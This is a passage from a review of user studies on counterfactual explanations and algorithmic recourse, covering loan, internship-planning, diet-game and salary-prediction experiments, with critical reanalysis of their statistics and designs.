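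Players had to find a healthy diet for an alien on each of three planets. They had a limited budget, and some leaves cost more than others. They set limits on how much of each plant the diet could include, and the software looked for a healthy diet within those limits. If it found none, a Help button offered suggestions. One group's suggestions came from User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), which some of the same researchers had developed. It looks for the closest better diet that changes one, two or three plants. Another group's came from Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE), a widely used program that tries to find counterfactuals close to the original but different from each other. A control group had no Help button.

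Of the 101 participants, 86 finished, and Suffian and colleagues analyzed data from 70, with 24 in the control group, 20 in the UFCE group and 26 in the DiCE group. Participants earned 5 points for each successful diet. Both counterfactual groups scored significantly higher than the control group, and the UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group (*p* = .022 after correction for multiple comparisons).

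Players in both counterfactual groups filled in the same menus, so the amount of feedback can't explain why UFCE did better. The content of the suggestions is a more likely reason. According to the paper's description of the game, the software showed the player the diet it had found and then fed that diet to the alien. Software that was better at finding healthy diets would therefore earn its players more points even if they learned nothing. Suffian and colleagues note that the DiCE group more often changed plants 1 and 3, which had no effect, and call this a wrong strategy. But if the software proposed those changes, they reflect how it generates suggestions at least as much as they reflect the players' strategy.

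A knowledge test after the game supports this interpretation. When players said which plants were relevant, the UFCE and DiCE groups didn't differ detectably (adjusted *p* = 1), although both did better than the control group (*p* = .014 and .026). Players apparently got higher scores with UFCE than with DiCE without learning more about the rule.

The comparison with the control group is more useful for the general question of whether counterfactuals help. It gives somewhat stronger evidence than the original Alien Zoo studies, which found only weak evidence that counterfactuals improve what players can say about the rule. However, the researchers excluded 8 of the 36 people in the DiCE group for failing an attention check, compared with 2 of 23 in the UFCE group and 3 of 27 in the control group. The remaining people in the DiCE group may therefore have been unusually careful.

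The researchers compared the two counterfactual groups on 16 survey questions. UFCE users also gave more favorable answers on 4 of these, including how much they had learned from the suggestions and how confident they felt in them. None of these differences would be statistically significant after correcting for 16 comparisons. Trust in the system as a whole was about the same in all three groups.

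To test whether giving feedback helps, researchers would have to use a single program, let only some players set the limits, and show each of the other players the suggestions a matched player had obtained, so that both got the same information. Suffian and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results don't contradict those of Kölmel and colleagues.

### Choosing limits for one's own recourse

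Giving users control may be worthwhile even if it doesn't help them understand the model. A loan applicant knows things the lender doesn't, for example that she can't earn more this year but could borrow less. If she can tell the software this, she should get more useful advice.

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) describes an experiment in which 30 people played loan applicants. They could restrict the changes the software could suggest, either by locking a feature or by setting a range, such as at most $200 more income. They could also weight each feature by how hard it would be to change. Each person tried four versions of the interface, with restrictions, weights, both or neither, and used each version for two applicants.

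People found the advice more satisfactory and easier to act on when they could use restrictions, weights, or both than when they had neither, but they also found these versions more mentally demanding. They rated the advice equally good with restrictions and with weights, but using weights alone took more effort and was more frustrating than using restrictions alone. When people had both, they used the weights much less than when they had only weights.

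The interviews show why. Twenty-three people questioned how the weights affected the result. One had given some features a weight of 10, and the software still changed them. People could see immediately whether the software had followed a restriction. This supports the idea that Kölmel and colleagues tested an unusually difficult form of control, since their sliders mostly set weights.

The benefit of control over no control is uncertain because people with control also saw about twice as many suggestions. In the version without restrictions or weights, people got one set of up to three suggestions. In the others, they could try up to five times and used a little over two attempts on average. Bove and colleagues had already found that people were more satisfied with several counterfactuals than with one. A fairer comparison would have let people in the basic version ask for more suggestions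 without stating any preferences.

Offering both kinds of control instead of one had little effect on success. Participants found useful advice in 95 percent of attempts with both, 92 percent with restrictions alone and 90 percent with weights alone. Each version had 60 attempts, so the largest gap is three attempts. The applicants were also imaginary, so participants had to invent the limits they set for the software.

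The researchers chose not to measure understanding because they regarded recourse as advice rather than an explanation of the model. Even so, fourteen participants said they would want to interact with the system however well it personalized its suggestions, and one said he would still wonder whether he had been given the best option. People may therefore value control because it reassures them that they haven't missed a better option.

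### Answering first, and explanations with gaps

Researchers can also make people think harder without giving them any controls. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each AI recommendation and instead follow a general rule about when to trust the system. They tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt this habit, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's advice. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize the results, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. So the frustration in the slider study is not by itself a reason to reject user control; the problem there was that the extra effort brought people no benefit.

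An obvious forcing function for counterfactuals is to have people predict the decision before they see the explanation. Someone who has just predicted that the lender will approve an income of 36 with a loan of 20 has a reason to care when she reads that approval would have required an income of 40. Participants made such predictions in the first half of the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, but all the groups did so, so the study can't show whether predicting first helped.

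A rough comparison doesn't suggest that predicting first has a large benefit. Celar and Byrne's participants only read their explained cases, and they were about as accurate on new cases about alcohol as participants who predicted first. But the studies used different wording and cases, so a proper test would give everyone the same counterfactuals and ask a random half to predict first.

Another approach is to leave something out of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in both. A partial counterfactual might tell a loan applicant that a higher income would have been enough, without saying how much higher. Celar and Byrne used counterfactuals like this but didn't compare them with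 complete ones. The missing number is also what the applicant most needs, so leaving it out would weaken recourse even if it improved understanding.

Software could also do some of the work that forcing functions leave to the user. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had a system predict what a person would probably choose and explain how the AI's choice differed. This addresses Miller's problem of finding the right foil without making the user state one. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations did more to improve people's ability to make decisions on their own than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and people's decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

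The experiment measured skill at the task, not understanding of the AI, and the explanations compared two choices instead of describing a change to the input. But the same idea could work for counterfactuals. Our lender could expect an applicant who reads "if your income had been 35" to assume that 35 is the threshold for everyone. It could add that an income of 35 is enough for a loan of 10 but a loan of 20 requires 40, so that she would learn about the trade-off without using a slider.

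## Experiments in which people act on the explanation

A loan applicant can understand a counterfactual explanation and still make a bad choice with it. Suppose a lender refuses a woman with an income of 32 thousand who asks for a loan of 12 thousand, and tells her that it would have approved the loan if her income were 36 thousand. She understands this, and she also knows that borrowing 2 thousand less counts as much as earning 1 thousand more. But she needs a car by March, and her next pay rise comes in July. If she waits for the pay rise because the explanation mentioned income, she gets the car four months late. She could instead have put 8 thousand of her savings toward the car and borrowed only 4 thousand, which the lender would have approved.

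Players in the Alien Zoo could also do well without understanding why the suggested diet worked, because they could copy it. A test of what people do with an explanation can therefore give a different result from a test of what they know. Celar and Byrne came close to testing action when they asked people whether they would drive, which was the only task on which people who read counterfactuals did better. But participants only had to judge whether driving was safe. Real applicants also have deadlines, savings and children, which the software usually has no data on.

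### Planning a second application

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), online participants played career counselors helping students whose internship applications had failed. A simple model had rejected each student based on their ratings in four skills, each from zero to five stars. The counselor could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the students were short of money and might lose their housing. Neither the model nor the software that produced the explanations took the timetable into account.

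In the first experiment, the counselor saw either a counterfactual, which gave a set of star ratings that would have succeeded, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. Lenders already use similar lists in credit scoring. Every participant worked with both kinds of explanation, in random order. In half of the tasks, the student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, timetable conflicts meant that following the counterfactual took three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

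The following timetable is invented, but the points are the weights of the study's model multiplied by ten. The student is 24 points short.

| | Points per course | Fall courses | Spring courses | Summer courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometry | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calculus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The change that needs the fewest courses is three more stars in statistics, worth exactly 24 points. Only two statistics courses run in the spring, so a student who follows this advice has to stay until the summer. She could be ready a semester earlier by taking algebra in the fall, then algebra and two statistics courses in the spring, for a total of 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 26 points. Seven combinations of up to four courses reach 24 points here, and this is the only one she can finish by the spring. The conflicting timetables in the first experiment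 also allowed seven successful combinations, only one of which took two semesters.

Reason codes for this student would list statistics, algebra and geometry. A counselor in a hurry can pick the most important courses on the list that run in the first two semesters, which gives the fast plan. This is risky because she doesn't know how many points the student needs. The counterfactual gives her a plan that is sure to work, but no information about the other three skills. If she tries to save time by replacing the third statistics course with algebra and calculus, the student gets 23 points and is refused again.

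### Similar success, slower plans

The second experiment compared reason codes with feature importance, shown as a bar for each skill. The third compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals, and Upadhyay and colleagues added timetables that conflicted with only one of the two counterfactuals. Each cell in the table gives the result for the other explanation first and for reason codes second.

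| | One counterfactual / reason codes | Feature importance / reason codes | Two counterfactuals / reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Successful plans | 78.5% / 77.2% | 81.0% / 79.2% | 88.1% / 72.3% |
| Semesters, no conflict | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.00 / 2.01 |
| Semesters, conflict with one counterfactual | – | – | 2.13 / 2.34 |
| Semesters, conflict | 2.90 / 2.47 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

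Counselors given one counterfactual succeeded about as often as those given reason codes (*p* = .57). Their successful plans took almost half a semester longer than those made with reason codes when the timetable conflicted with the advice (*p* < .0001), and slightly less time when it didn't (*p* = .0002). Most counselors given the counterfactual followed it closely, while those given reason codes mentioned time more often when they described their choices.

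The counterfactual always described a plan that would work, so every failed plan in that condition must have departed from it. The reported success rate was 78.5 percent, so more than a fifth of plans departed from the counterfactual and failed. Some participants said they had left out a late course and tried to make up for it with other courses, a gamble like the one that fails in the example above. Following the advice too closely was therefore only part of the problem, because people who sensibly tried to avoid a delay had little information to help them.

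People were much more successful with two counterfactuals than with reason codes (*p* < .0001), but the delay remained. One counselor felt that "no matter what Harper would be risking coming close to being evicted", although the timetable was supposed to allow a faster plan. A second counterfactual helped people finish sooner when only one of the two conflicted with the timetable, because they could pick the other. No experiment compared one counterfactual with two, so we can't tell exactly how much the second one added.

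The average number of semesters counts only successful plans, which makes risky plans look better than they are. A fair comparison has to combine speed and success, as the participants' payment did. They earned 5 cents for a success after two semesters and 1 cent for a success after three. If the overall success rates also applied to the conflicting timetables, plans made with reason codes earned more than twice as much on average as plans made with a counterfactual, at about 2.4 cents versus 1.1 cents in the first experiment and about 2.6 versus 1.1 in the third.

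But this depends on how much a delay matters. By the same rough calculation, two counterfactuals would be better than reason codes if a late internship were worth more than about three quarters of an early one. Many students would probably prefer an 88 percent chance of an internship after three semesters to a 72 percent chance of one that might come sooner, but a student facing eviction might not.

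Whether counterfactuals help also depends on how often the advice conflicts with a person's circumstances. In the first experiment, they shortened plans by 0.08 semesters when there was no conflict and lengthened them by 0.43 when there was one, so they would speed up plans on average only if conflicts arose in fewer than about one case in six. Upadhyay and colleagues regard conflict as the more realistic condition, because no algorithm can know everything that matters to an applicant. This is reasonable, but the experiment can't show how common or severe such conflicts are in real life, because the researchers chose both.

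The model also suited reason codes. It added up weighted stars, so a counselor needed little more than a ranking of the skills to compare courses. The list came from the model's general weights and would have been the same for every student, apart from the names of the skills. If the value of a statistics course depended on how much algebra a student had already taken, a list would be a less reliable guide, but the nearest counterfactual would still work.

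More detail didn't necessarily help. In the second experiment, the bars showed how much more important one skill was than another, but plans under a conflicting timetable took slightly longer with the bars than with the plain list (*p* = .01). Participants reported concentrating more on the top skill, which the timetable didn't offer in the first semester. About three quarters still preferred the bars to the list, and similar proportions preferred one or two counterfactuals to the list.

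If applicants could state their limits, as in the study of customized recourse, the software could search for the fast plan itself, which might remove much of the delay. Applicants could also check their own plans if institutions let them test as many as they liked, but Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions resist this because they want to protect their models and stop people from gaming them.

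### Deciding on loans with an unreliable AI

The internship counselors were acting for people the system had refused. In other experiments, people make the decision themselves with the AI's advice, as a loan officer might. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* reports one such experiment with 288 people. After eight practice cases with feedback, each person accepted or rejected eight loan applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision.

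One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83 percent. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: three similar past applications, a chart of feature importance, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The researchers deliberately chose eight cases on which the AI did worse than its stated accuracy, getting only five right.

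The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals increased accuracy, although participants rated them as harder to understand than feature importance (*p* = .015). The evidence for the increase in accuracy is weak. Its *p*-value was .0149, above the threshold of .01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses, and no two of the six groups differed significantly in pairwise comparisons.

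If the gain was real, it might have come from understanding or just from following the AI more often. Following alone would not have helped much, because the AI was right in only five of the eight cases. Agreeing with it 10 percentage points more often in every case would have raised accuracy by 10 points on those five and lowered it by 10 on the other three, an overall gain of 2.5 points. The reported effect corresponds to roughly 10 points.

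A later analysis in the paper separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. According to the abstract, counterfactuals increased reliance when the AI was right. But the figure behind this claim compares the effect on right advice with the effect on wrong advice, so people could have produced the same figure just by rejecting more wrong advice. The accuracy results suggest that they did. Read in the usual way, these results imply that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong (*p* = .0015) and had almost no effect when it was right.

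So people seem to have caught some of the AI's mistakes rather than followed it blindly. This result is more interesting than the one in the abstract, but it is fragile, because the researchers ran this analysis after their planned tests and it depends on just three applications. Catching a mistake also doesn't prove that someone understands the AI. The altered applications may have taught people something about lending, or made them look more carefully at the details. The layout is less likely to have helped, because people who saw similar past applications in almost the same layout showed no measurable benefit.

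People were bad at telling good advice from bad, whatever counterfactuals contributed. The paper's table of results for each case doesn't separate the types of explanation, but its percentages are consistent with a total of 240, the number of people who saw the AI's advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 88% agreed (2 cases) | 79% agreed (2 cases) |
| Low confidence | 57% agreed (3 cases) | 72% agreed (1 case) |

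On average across the cases, participants agreed with the AI 69 percent of the time when it was right and 77 percent of the time when it was wrong. They made the correct decision in 52 percent of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would have given them 62.5 percent. Some of the agreement with wrong advice may not be overreliance, because people may have misjudged the same applications on their own. The AI's stated confidence clearly affected agreement, which was 84 percent in high-confidence cases and 61 percent in low-confidence ones.

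The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, which might help people benefit from a demanding explanation. Among participants who saw explanations, those with high and low scores did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (*p* = .47). The margin of error on accuracy rules out a difference of more than about 6 percentage points, though that figure combines all four types of explanation.

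Upadhyay and colleagues found much the same. Their main results held for both halves of their sample, except that in the second experiment only people with a high need for cognition made significantly slower plans with the bars than with the plain list. Perhaps they paid more attention to the bars, which may have directed their thinking to the wrong thing.

### Judges and clinicians

Most of these participants were new to the decisions they were making. Professionals know their subject and have their own reasons for a decision, which may change how they use a counterfactual. Yacoby and others studied this with judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). The judges saw recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The counterfactuals described changes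 to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation, for example to stricter supervision.

Some judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One read that a pending charge would have changed the recommendation and replied that such a charge could certainly change the decision. Once the judges realized that the defendant's record had not changed, they saw no reason to reconsider. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the judges ultimately ignored the counterfactuals and relied on their own expertise.

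This may not have been a mistake. A refused applicant can try to make the changes a counterfactual describes, but a judge has to decide about the defendant as they are. A judge can learn something about how the tool works from an imaginary pending charge, but nothing new about the defendant. The judges were also annoyed when a counterfactual mentioned a pending charge without details, because they wanted to consider the alleged crime itself.

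One judge did describe a sensible use for the explanations, which was to look for faults in the tool, as people did with the Space Invaders agent. If a hypothetical change to the defendant's record moved the recommendation a long way, such as from one phone call a month to electronic monitoring, the judge might trust the tool less and revisit the decision. But what judges say they might do is weak evidence, and it is hard to score how they handle wrong recommendations when there is no agreed right answer about whom to release.

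Clinical assessments are easier to check than loan decisions. Lee and Chew (2023) gave clinical experts and laypeople AI assessments of a physical condition, some of which were wrong. According to Upadhyay and colleagues' summary, both groups relied less on the wrong assessments when given counterfactual explanations than when given feature-based ones. In the later analysis of the loan decisions, the benefit of counterfactuals also seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong.

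This seems to conflict with the internship experiments, in which people relied on counterfactuals too much. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the two settings. One difference is that a clinician reads a counterfactual as evidence about the AI's assessment, whereas for the internship counselor the counterfactual was itself the advice. If the AI calls a movement abnormal but would have called it normal after a trivial change, the clinician has a reason to doubt the assessment. The same explanation could therefore make people more critical of a decision but less critical of the suggested remedy.

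Other experiments don't support the claim that counterfactuals generally protect people from bad advice. People relied on the system more when they saw rules containing counterfactuals in the insulin study, and when they saw range counterfactuals in the house-price study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. Neither study showed that people got better at deciding when to follow the system.

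### Whether people would take the advice

Recourse helps only if the applicant is willing to act on it. Most methods choose the nearest counterfactual on the assumption that people prefer smaller changes. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this assumption on 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan.

Participants imagined applying for a loan of a third of their annual income and submitted real information on 16 features, including their education, job, and housing type and location. Two weeks later, they learned that the application had failed and received five profiles that they were told would have succeeded. One changed as few features as possible, and another was the closest overall to the participant's own. The researchers chose the other three at random from a pool of suitable profiles. They measured closeness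 by dividing each numerical change by the feature's range and adding up the results, much as Wachter and colleagues did with a different divisor.

For each suggestion, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether it reasonably explained the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues analyzed 1,738 pairs of ratings after removing 72 suggestions that included a change the participant considered impossible.

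Participants' ratings of the explanation were unrelated to the number of changes (*p* = 1.00) or their total size (*p* = .35). Some people found a small change unconvincing. One participant who was told a university degree would have made the difference asked, "That's it?" Others accepted a long list of changes because it made them feel far from qualifying.

Willingness to act depended on distance (*p* < .001 for both measures). It was highest for the smallest changes, fell as they grew, and then leveled off. This partly supports the standard methods. A lender that suggests one small change is more likely to persuade an applicant to act than one that suggests six, but beyond some point, making a long list slightly shorter probably makes little difference.

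The measure of distance also ignores how hard a change is. Moving to Tokyo counts as 1, and so does rising from ordinary employee to company president. Working one or two years longer for the same employer counts as 0.2, although one participant noted that it only requires waiting. The internship experiments had the same problem, because the nearest successful application was not the one a student could reach soonest. Tominaga and colleagues also found large differences between individuals and recommend that methods account for them.

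The result about explanations is weaker evidence against the standard methods than it looks, because the explanations were false. The imaginary lender refused everyone who asked for more than a quarter of their income, and everyone had asked for a third. Income was therefore the whole reason for the refusal, but the researchers left it out of the profiles so that people would consider other changes. The suggested profiles came from people who earned at least a third more. Working from home for two more hours a day would not have got anyone the loan, so participants who doubted such an explanation were right. People might find a small change much more convincing if it involved something that had affected the decision.

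The second rating also measures only stated intent. There was no loan, so participants had nothing to gain from carrying out a suggestion, and agreeing to take a language test is much easier than taking one. A lender could get better evidence by randomly sending refused applicants the nearest counterfactual, a choice of several counterfactuals, or a list of reasons, then recording how many applied again, how long they took and whether they succeeded.

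## Ratings, preferences and mistaken beliefs

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation without testing what they learned from it. The answers are still useful, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, and the formulas developers use to choose between counterfactuals are supposed to reflect what people want.

### When people want a counterfactual

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to imagine six puzzling moments in an automated home or office, such as a speaker playing when they expected silence. For each moment, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but they also came last more often.

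Participants tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing, especially if the counterfactual named something they could change. These findings are plausible, but the participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and the paper gives no *p*-values for these comparisons.

Besides urgency, the six scenes also differed in how much information the explanations gave. In one, the causal explanation for the speaker being off was "because no rule was executed", which explains almost nothing, while the counterfactual was that it would be on if there were no meeting. In another, both explanations for a locked door mentioned only that it was before 8:30. People may simply have picked the more informative sentence or, when the information was the same, the shorter one.

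Participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactuals (4.24 against 2.94), but they rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). The low rating for the counterfactuals' language may be due to the software's sentence template, which produced "The blinds would be rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off", where a person would have written "on" instead of "not off".

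A much larger study also found that preferences depend on the situation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Participants ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed all the causes, one was a counterfactual, and the others compared the person with someone else or with their own past.

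Participants rated the full list of causes best overall on every question, including how well it helped them understand the decision. The counterfactual came second to last on that question and on whether it had enough detail. But it was among the favorites for the refused loan, where the explanation was that applicants could have had the loan with a job and an income above $40,000. This fits the smart-home result, since someone who has just been refused a loan presumably wants to know how to get one.

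People also found it easier to pick out the important information in the counterfactual than in the full list, even though they thought the list explained more. Short explanations may therefore be easy to read but still leave people feeling that something is missing. The rankings don't measure whether people learned more from the list.

### How much detail people want

In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues at Bielefeld University looked for the right amount of detail in an explanation. They had 280 online participants rate explanations of a model that judged credit risk. Each participant saw one of three types: a plain explanation ("because X"), a counterfactual ("if X had been different"), or a complex counterfactual, which added a change that would not have been enough ("even if X were different"). The explanations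 mentioned one, two or three features.

About 75 percent of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70 percent for each of the other two types. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" at a medium level of complexity. But the best level of detail depends on which question the researcher asks. When participants were asked whether the explanation had enough detail, the complex counterfactuals did best, satisfying over half of them, compared with about 40 percent for the other types. Satisfaction with the detail also rose with the number of features, from about 35 percent for one feature to 50 percent for two and 60 percent for three.

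These results are preliminary, and some of the percentages don't fit together. Liedeker and colleagues report that over 80 percent of participants find explanations with two or three features understandable, but when they split the explanations by type as well as number of features, the most understandable combinations reach only about 75 percent. The complex counterfactuals also seem to have had at least two features each, so some of their advantage on detail may come from the extra feature rather than the "even if". The finding that one feature is too few is more believable, because the University of Ulm group had also found that people preferred two or three changes to one.

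### Whether computed suggestions seem practical

*Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared the original method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a newer method that is also designed to keep the suggested changes realistic and consistent with each other. The 135 participants read about "Charlie", whom a model had predicted to earn less than $50,000 or to fail a school course. They rated each method's suggestions on criteria such as whether they made sense and whether Charlie could realistically act on them. At the end, 113 participants preferred CARE and 22 preferred the older method.

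That is a large majority, but the comparison was uneven. CARE gave five suggestions and the older method gave one. Everyone also saw CARE first, so they went from five suggestions to one. People may simply have liked having more suggestions, as in the study by Bove and colleagues.

The results for the two kinds of prediction support this suspicion. For predictions of income, the methods differed significantly only on the two questions about the number and variety of suggestions. For the school course, CARE did better on every rating question. But the older method often suggested changing only Charlie's age, and for the course this meant becoming younger. The researchers had told CARE that age could not go down, but had not given the older method this rule. People were right to find the advice impractical, but a developer could fix this by adding the rule to the older method.

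### Scores that computers calculate

Developers usually compare counterfactuals using computed scores, such as the number of features changed. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested seven of these scores against ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an overall quality score.

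Of the seven computed scores, only the trust score was significantly related to ratings of overall quality across all 85 counterfactuals. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases with the new answer than to cases with any other answer. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounted for less than a tenth of their variation. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

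Strong relationships in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. In the mushroom data set, the ratings were negatively related to several scores, including one for how unrelated the changed features were to each other, but in the obesity data set they were positively related to that score. However, with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger. The researchers also calculated 126 correlations within the data sets, so about six would look significant by chance.

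The direction of these relationships is also uncertain. The researchers interpret the mushroom result as showing that people prefer fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The average answer on whether the explanations were understandable was 1.87, which would be a very poor rating if the scale had been reversed. If the correlations used the same numbers, people preferred more and larger changes to the mushrooms. The relationships are inconsistent either way, but any advice about which changes people like depends on how the answers were coded.

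The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven scores. Most of the resulting models did worse than guessing the average rating every time, and using more scores didn't reliably help. The models may have done poorly partly because all the counterfactuals came from one program, their average ratings were close together, and individual raters often disagreed. A wider range of good and bad explanations would be a fairer test of the scores.

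### Which suggestion a person would choose

Choudhury and colleagues measured choices instead of ratings. In their pilot study, 20 participants each saw 20 pairs of counterfactual suggestions for getting a loan. In every pair, one suggestion was closer by the usual measure, and the other was closer once the changes were weighted by the researchers' guesses about how hard they were. Participants preferred the suggestion that was closer by the usual measure in 63.81 percent of cases. The researchers present this as a poor result for closeness, but it shows that plain distance predicted people's choices better than the weighted measure did. Because the study used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, we can't infer from it how often people prefer the closest suggestion in general.

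Participants' comments showed why the guesses failed. People disagreed about which changes were hard, with one putting education at the far end of the list and another putting credit score there. So in a second study, the researchers gave each person their own weights. If $w_i$ is how hard a person finds it to change feature $i$, the distance becomes

$$D(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\mathrm{Range}_i}$$

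where the range is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values. The researchers estimated the weights from each person's choices between 25 pairs of suggestions. In a later session, they offered new pairs in which one suggestion was closer by plain distance and the other by the person's own weights. The 41 participants chose the second kind 80.2 percent of the time.

This is stronger evidence than the pilot's because the weights came from earlier choices. It also suggests that distance is a reasonable guide to what people want, as long as it accounts for how difficult each change is for them.

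The second study also found that people have limits on the changes they will accept. Interviewers made a suggestion gradually more demanding until the participant rejected it or switched to the alternative. One person wouldn't consider any income increase above 20 percent, because it would mean changing jobs. From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a two-stage model of choice, in which people first discard any suggestion that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the remaining one with the lowest personal distance.

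The lender would approve the applicant with an income of 30 and a loan of 10 if she earned 5 more or borrowed 10 less. If both features have the same range and she finds it three times as hard to earn an extra thousand as to borrow a thousand less, the weighted distances for earning more and borrowing less are in the ratio 15 to 10. The model therefore predicts that she would rather borrow less. But if she needs to borrow at least 4, she discards that suggestion in the first stage and chooses the higher income.

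The model correctly predicted 84.37 percent of choices, but that is only 27 out of 32, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 93 percent. Choudhury and colleagues offered 369 choices designed to find people's limits and kept only those in which both suggestions were acceptable, so they tested the second stage but not the first. They acknowledge that they also developed the model from the same study. Their claim that it improves on plain distance by 34 percent is based on comparing these 32 choices with the pilot, which had different people and pairs.

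### Mistaking the model for the world

People can also learn something false from a true counterfactual. Suppose a model predicts salaries from data in which people who rent penthouses tend to earn more. It may then be true that the model would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented a penthouse. But people rent penthouses because they earn a lot, not the other way around. If Tom takes the explanation as advice and rents one, his predicted salary will rise, but his actual salary won't, and he will have less money after paying the rent.

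This mistake is harder to make with a loan. The lender's software makes the decision, so a change that reverses its output gets the applicant the loan. A model that predicts salaries or diseases only estimates them, so a counterfactual that changes the estimate may be useless as advice on earning more or avoiding the disease. The question of whether Charlie could act on a suggestion to earn over $50,000 did not distinguish between changing the model's prediction and changing Charlie's income.

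Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. In two experiments, a total of 364 people advised Tom on how to increase his salary. They considered nine facts about him. Some could plausibly affect pay, such as an advanced degree, while others were probably irrelevant, such as an office plant, or results of high pay, such as the penthouse.

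The first experiment had 93 participants. One group read nothing about AI. A second group read that an AI system used these facts to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read a counterfactual for each fact, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant", followed by the higher prediction. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with a plant to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy one to earn more.

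People who read the counterfactuals were significantly more willing to recommend the changes than either other group (*p* < .001 for both). But they didn't differ detectably from the group that saw only the prediction in how strongly they expected people with a plant, for example, to earn more (*p* = .36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not just what they thought would predict one. The overall effect was small. It wasn't significant for the degree or for the choice between public and private employment, probably because people already thought these mattered.

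The second experiment, with 271 participants, replicated the result and also tested a correction. Half of the participants read a note, which they saw again before the questions. For the counterfactual group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary may not cause it, and that the same applied to the explanations. People who read the counterfactuals with this note were less willing to recommend the changes than those who read them without it (*p* = .01). They were no longer significantly more willing than people who had seen only the prediction.

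Any developer could easily add the note. But participants read it repeatedly in a short experiment, and it was close to an instruction on how to answer. Someone who sees it once under a health app's prediction might not remember it when deciding what to do.

The experiments also don't show that the counterfactual wording misled people. The group that saw only the prediction wasn't told whether each fact raised or lowered it, while the counterfactual group learned that a plant raised it. A causal explanation, such as "the system predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant", might mislead people just as much. Another group could be told that the system gives higher predictions to people with plants, without explaining Tom's case. If that group favoured plants as strongly, the effect would come from the information rather than the counterfactual.

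### Feeling that one understands

People with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, which Kölmel and colleagues suspected was an illusion of explanatory depth. Psychologists usually demonstrate this kind of overconfidence with a familiar device such as a zipper. People rate their understanding of it, try to write out step by step how it works, and then rate themselves again. The second rating is usually lower, because the attempt has shown them what they don't know. Chromik and others found a similar drop in self-ratings when people had to apply what an explanation had taught them.

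Counterfactuals could easily encourage this illusion because they are short. An applicant who reads that an income of 35 would have been enough understands that sentence completely and may mistake this for understanding how the lender decides. Researchers add to the confusion when they ask whether an explanation is understandable, as both Bielefeld studies did, because a person can truthfully say yes without knowing anything about how the loan size affects the decision.

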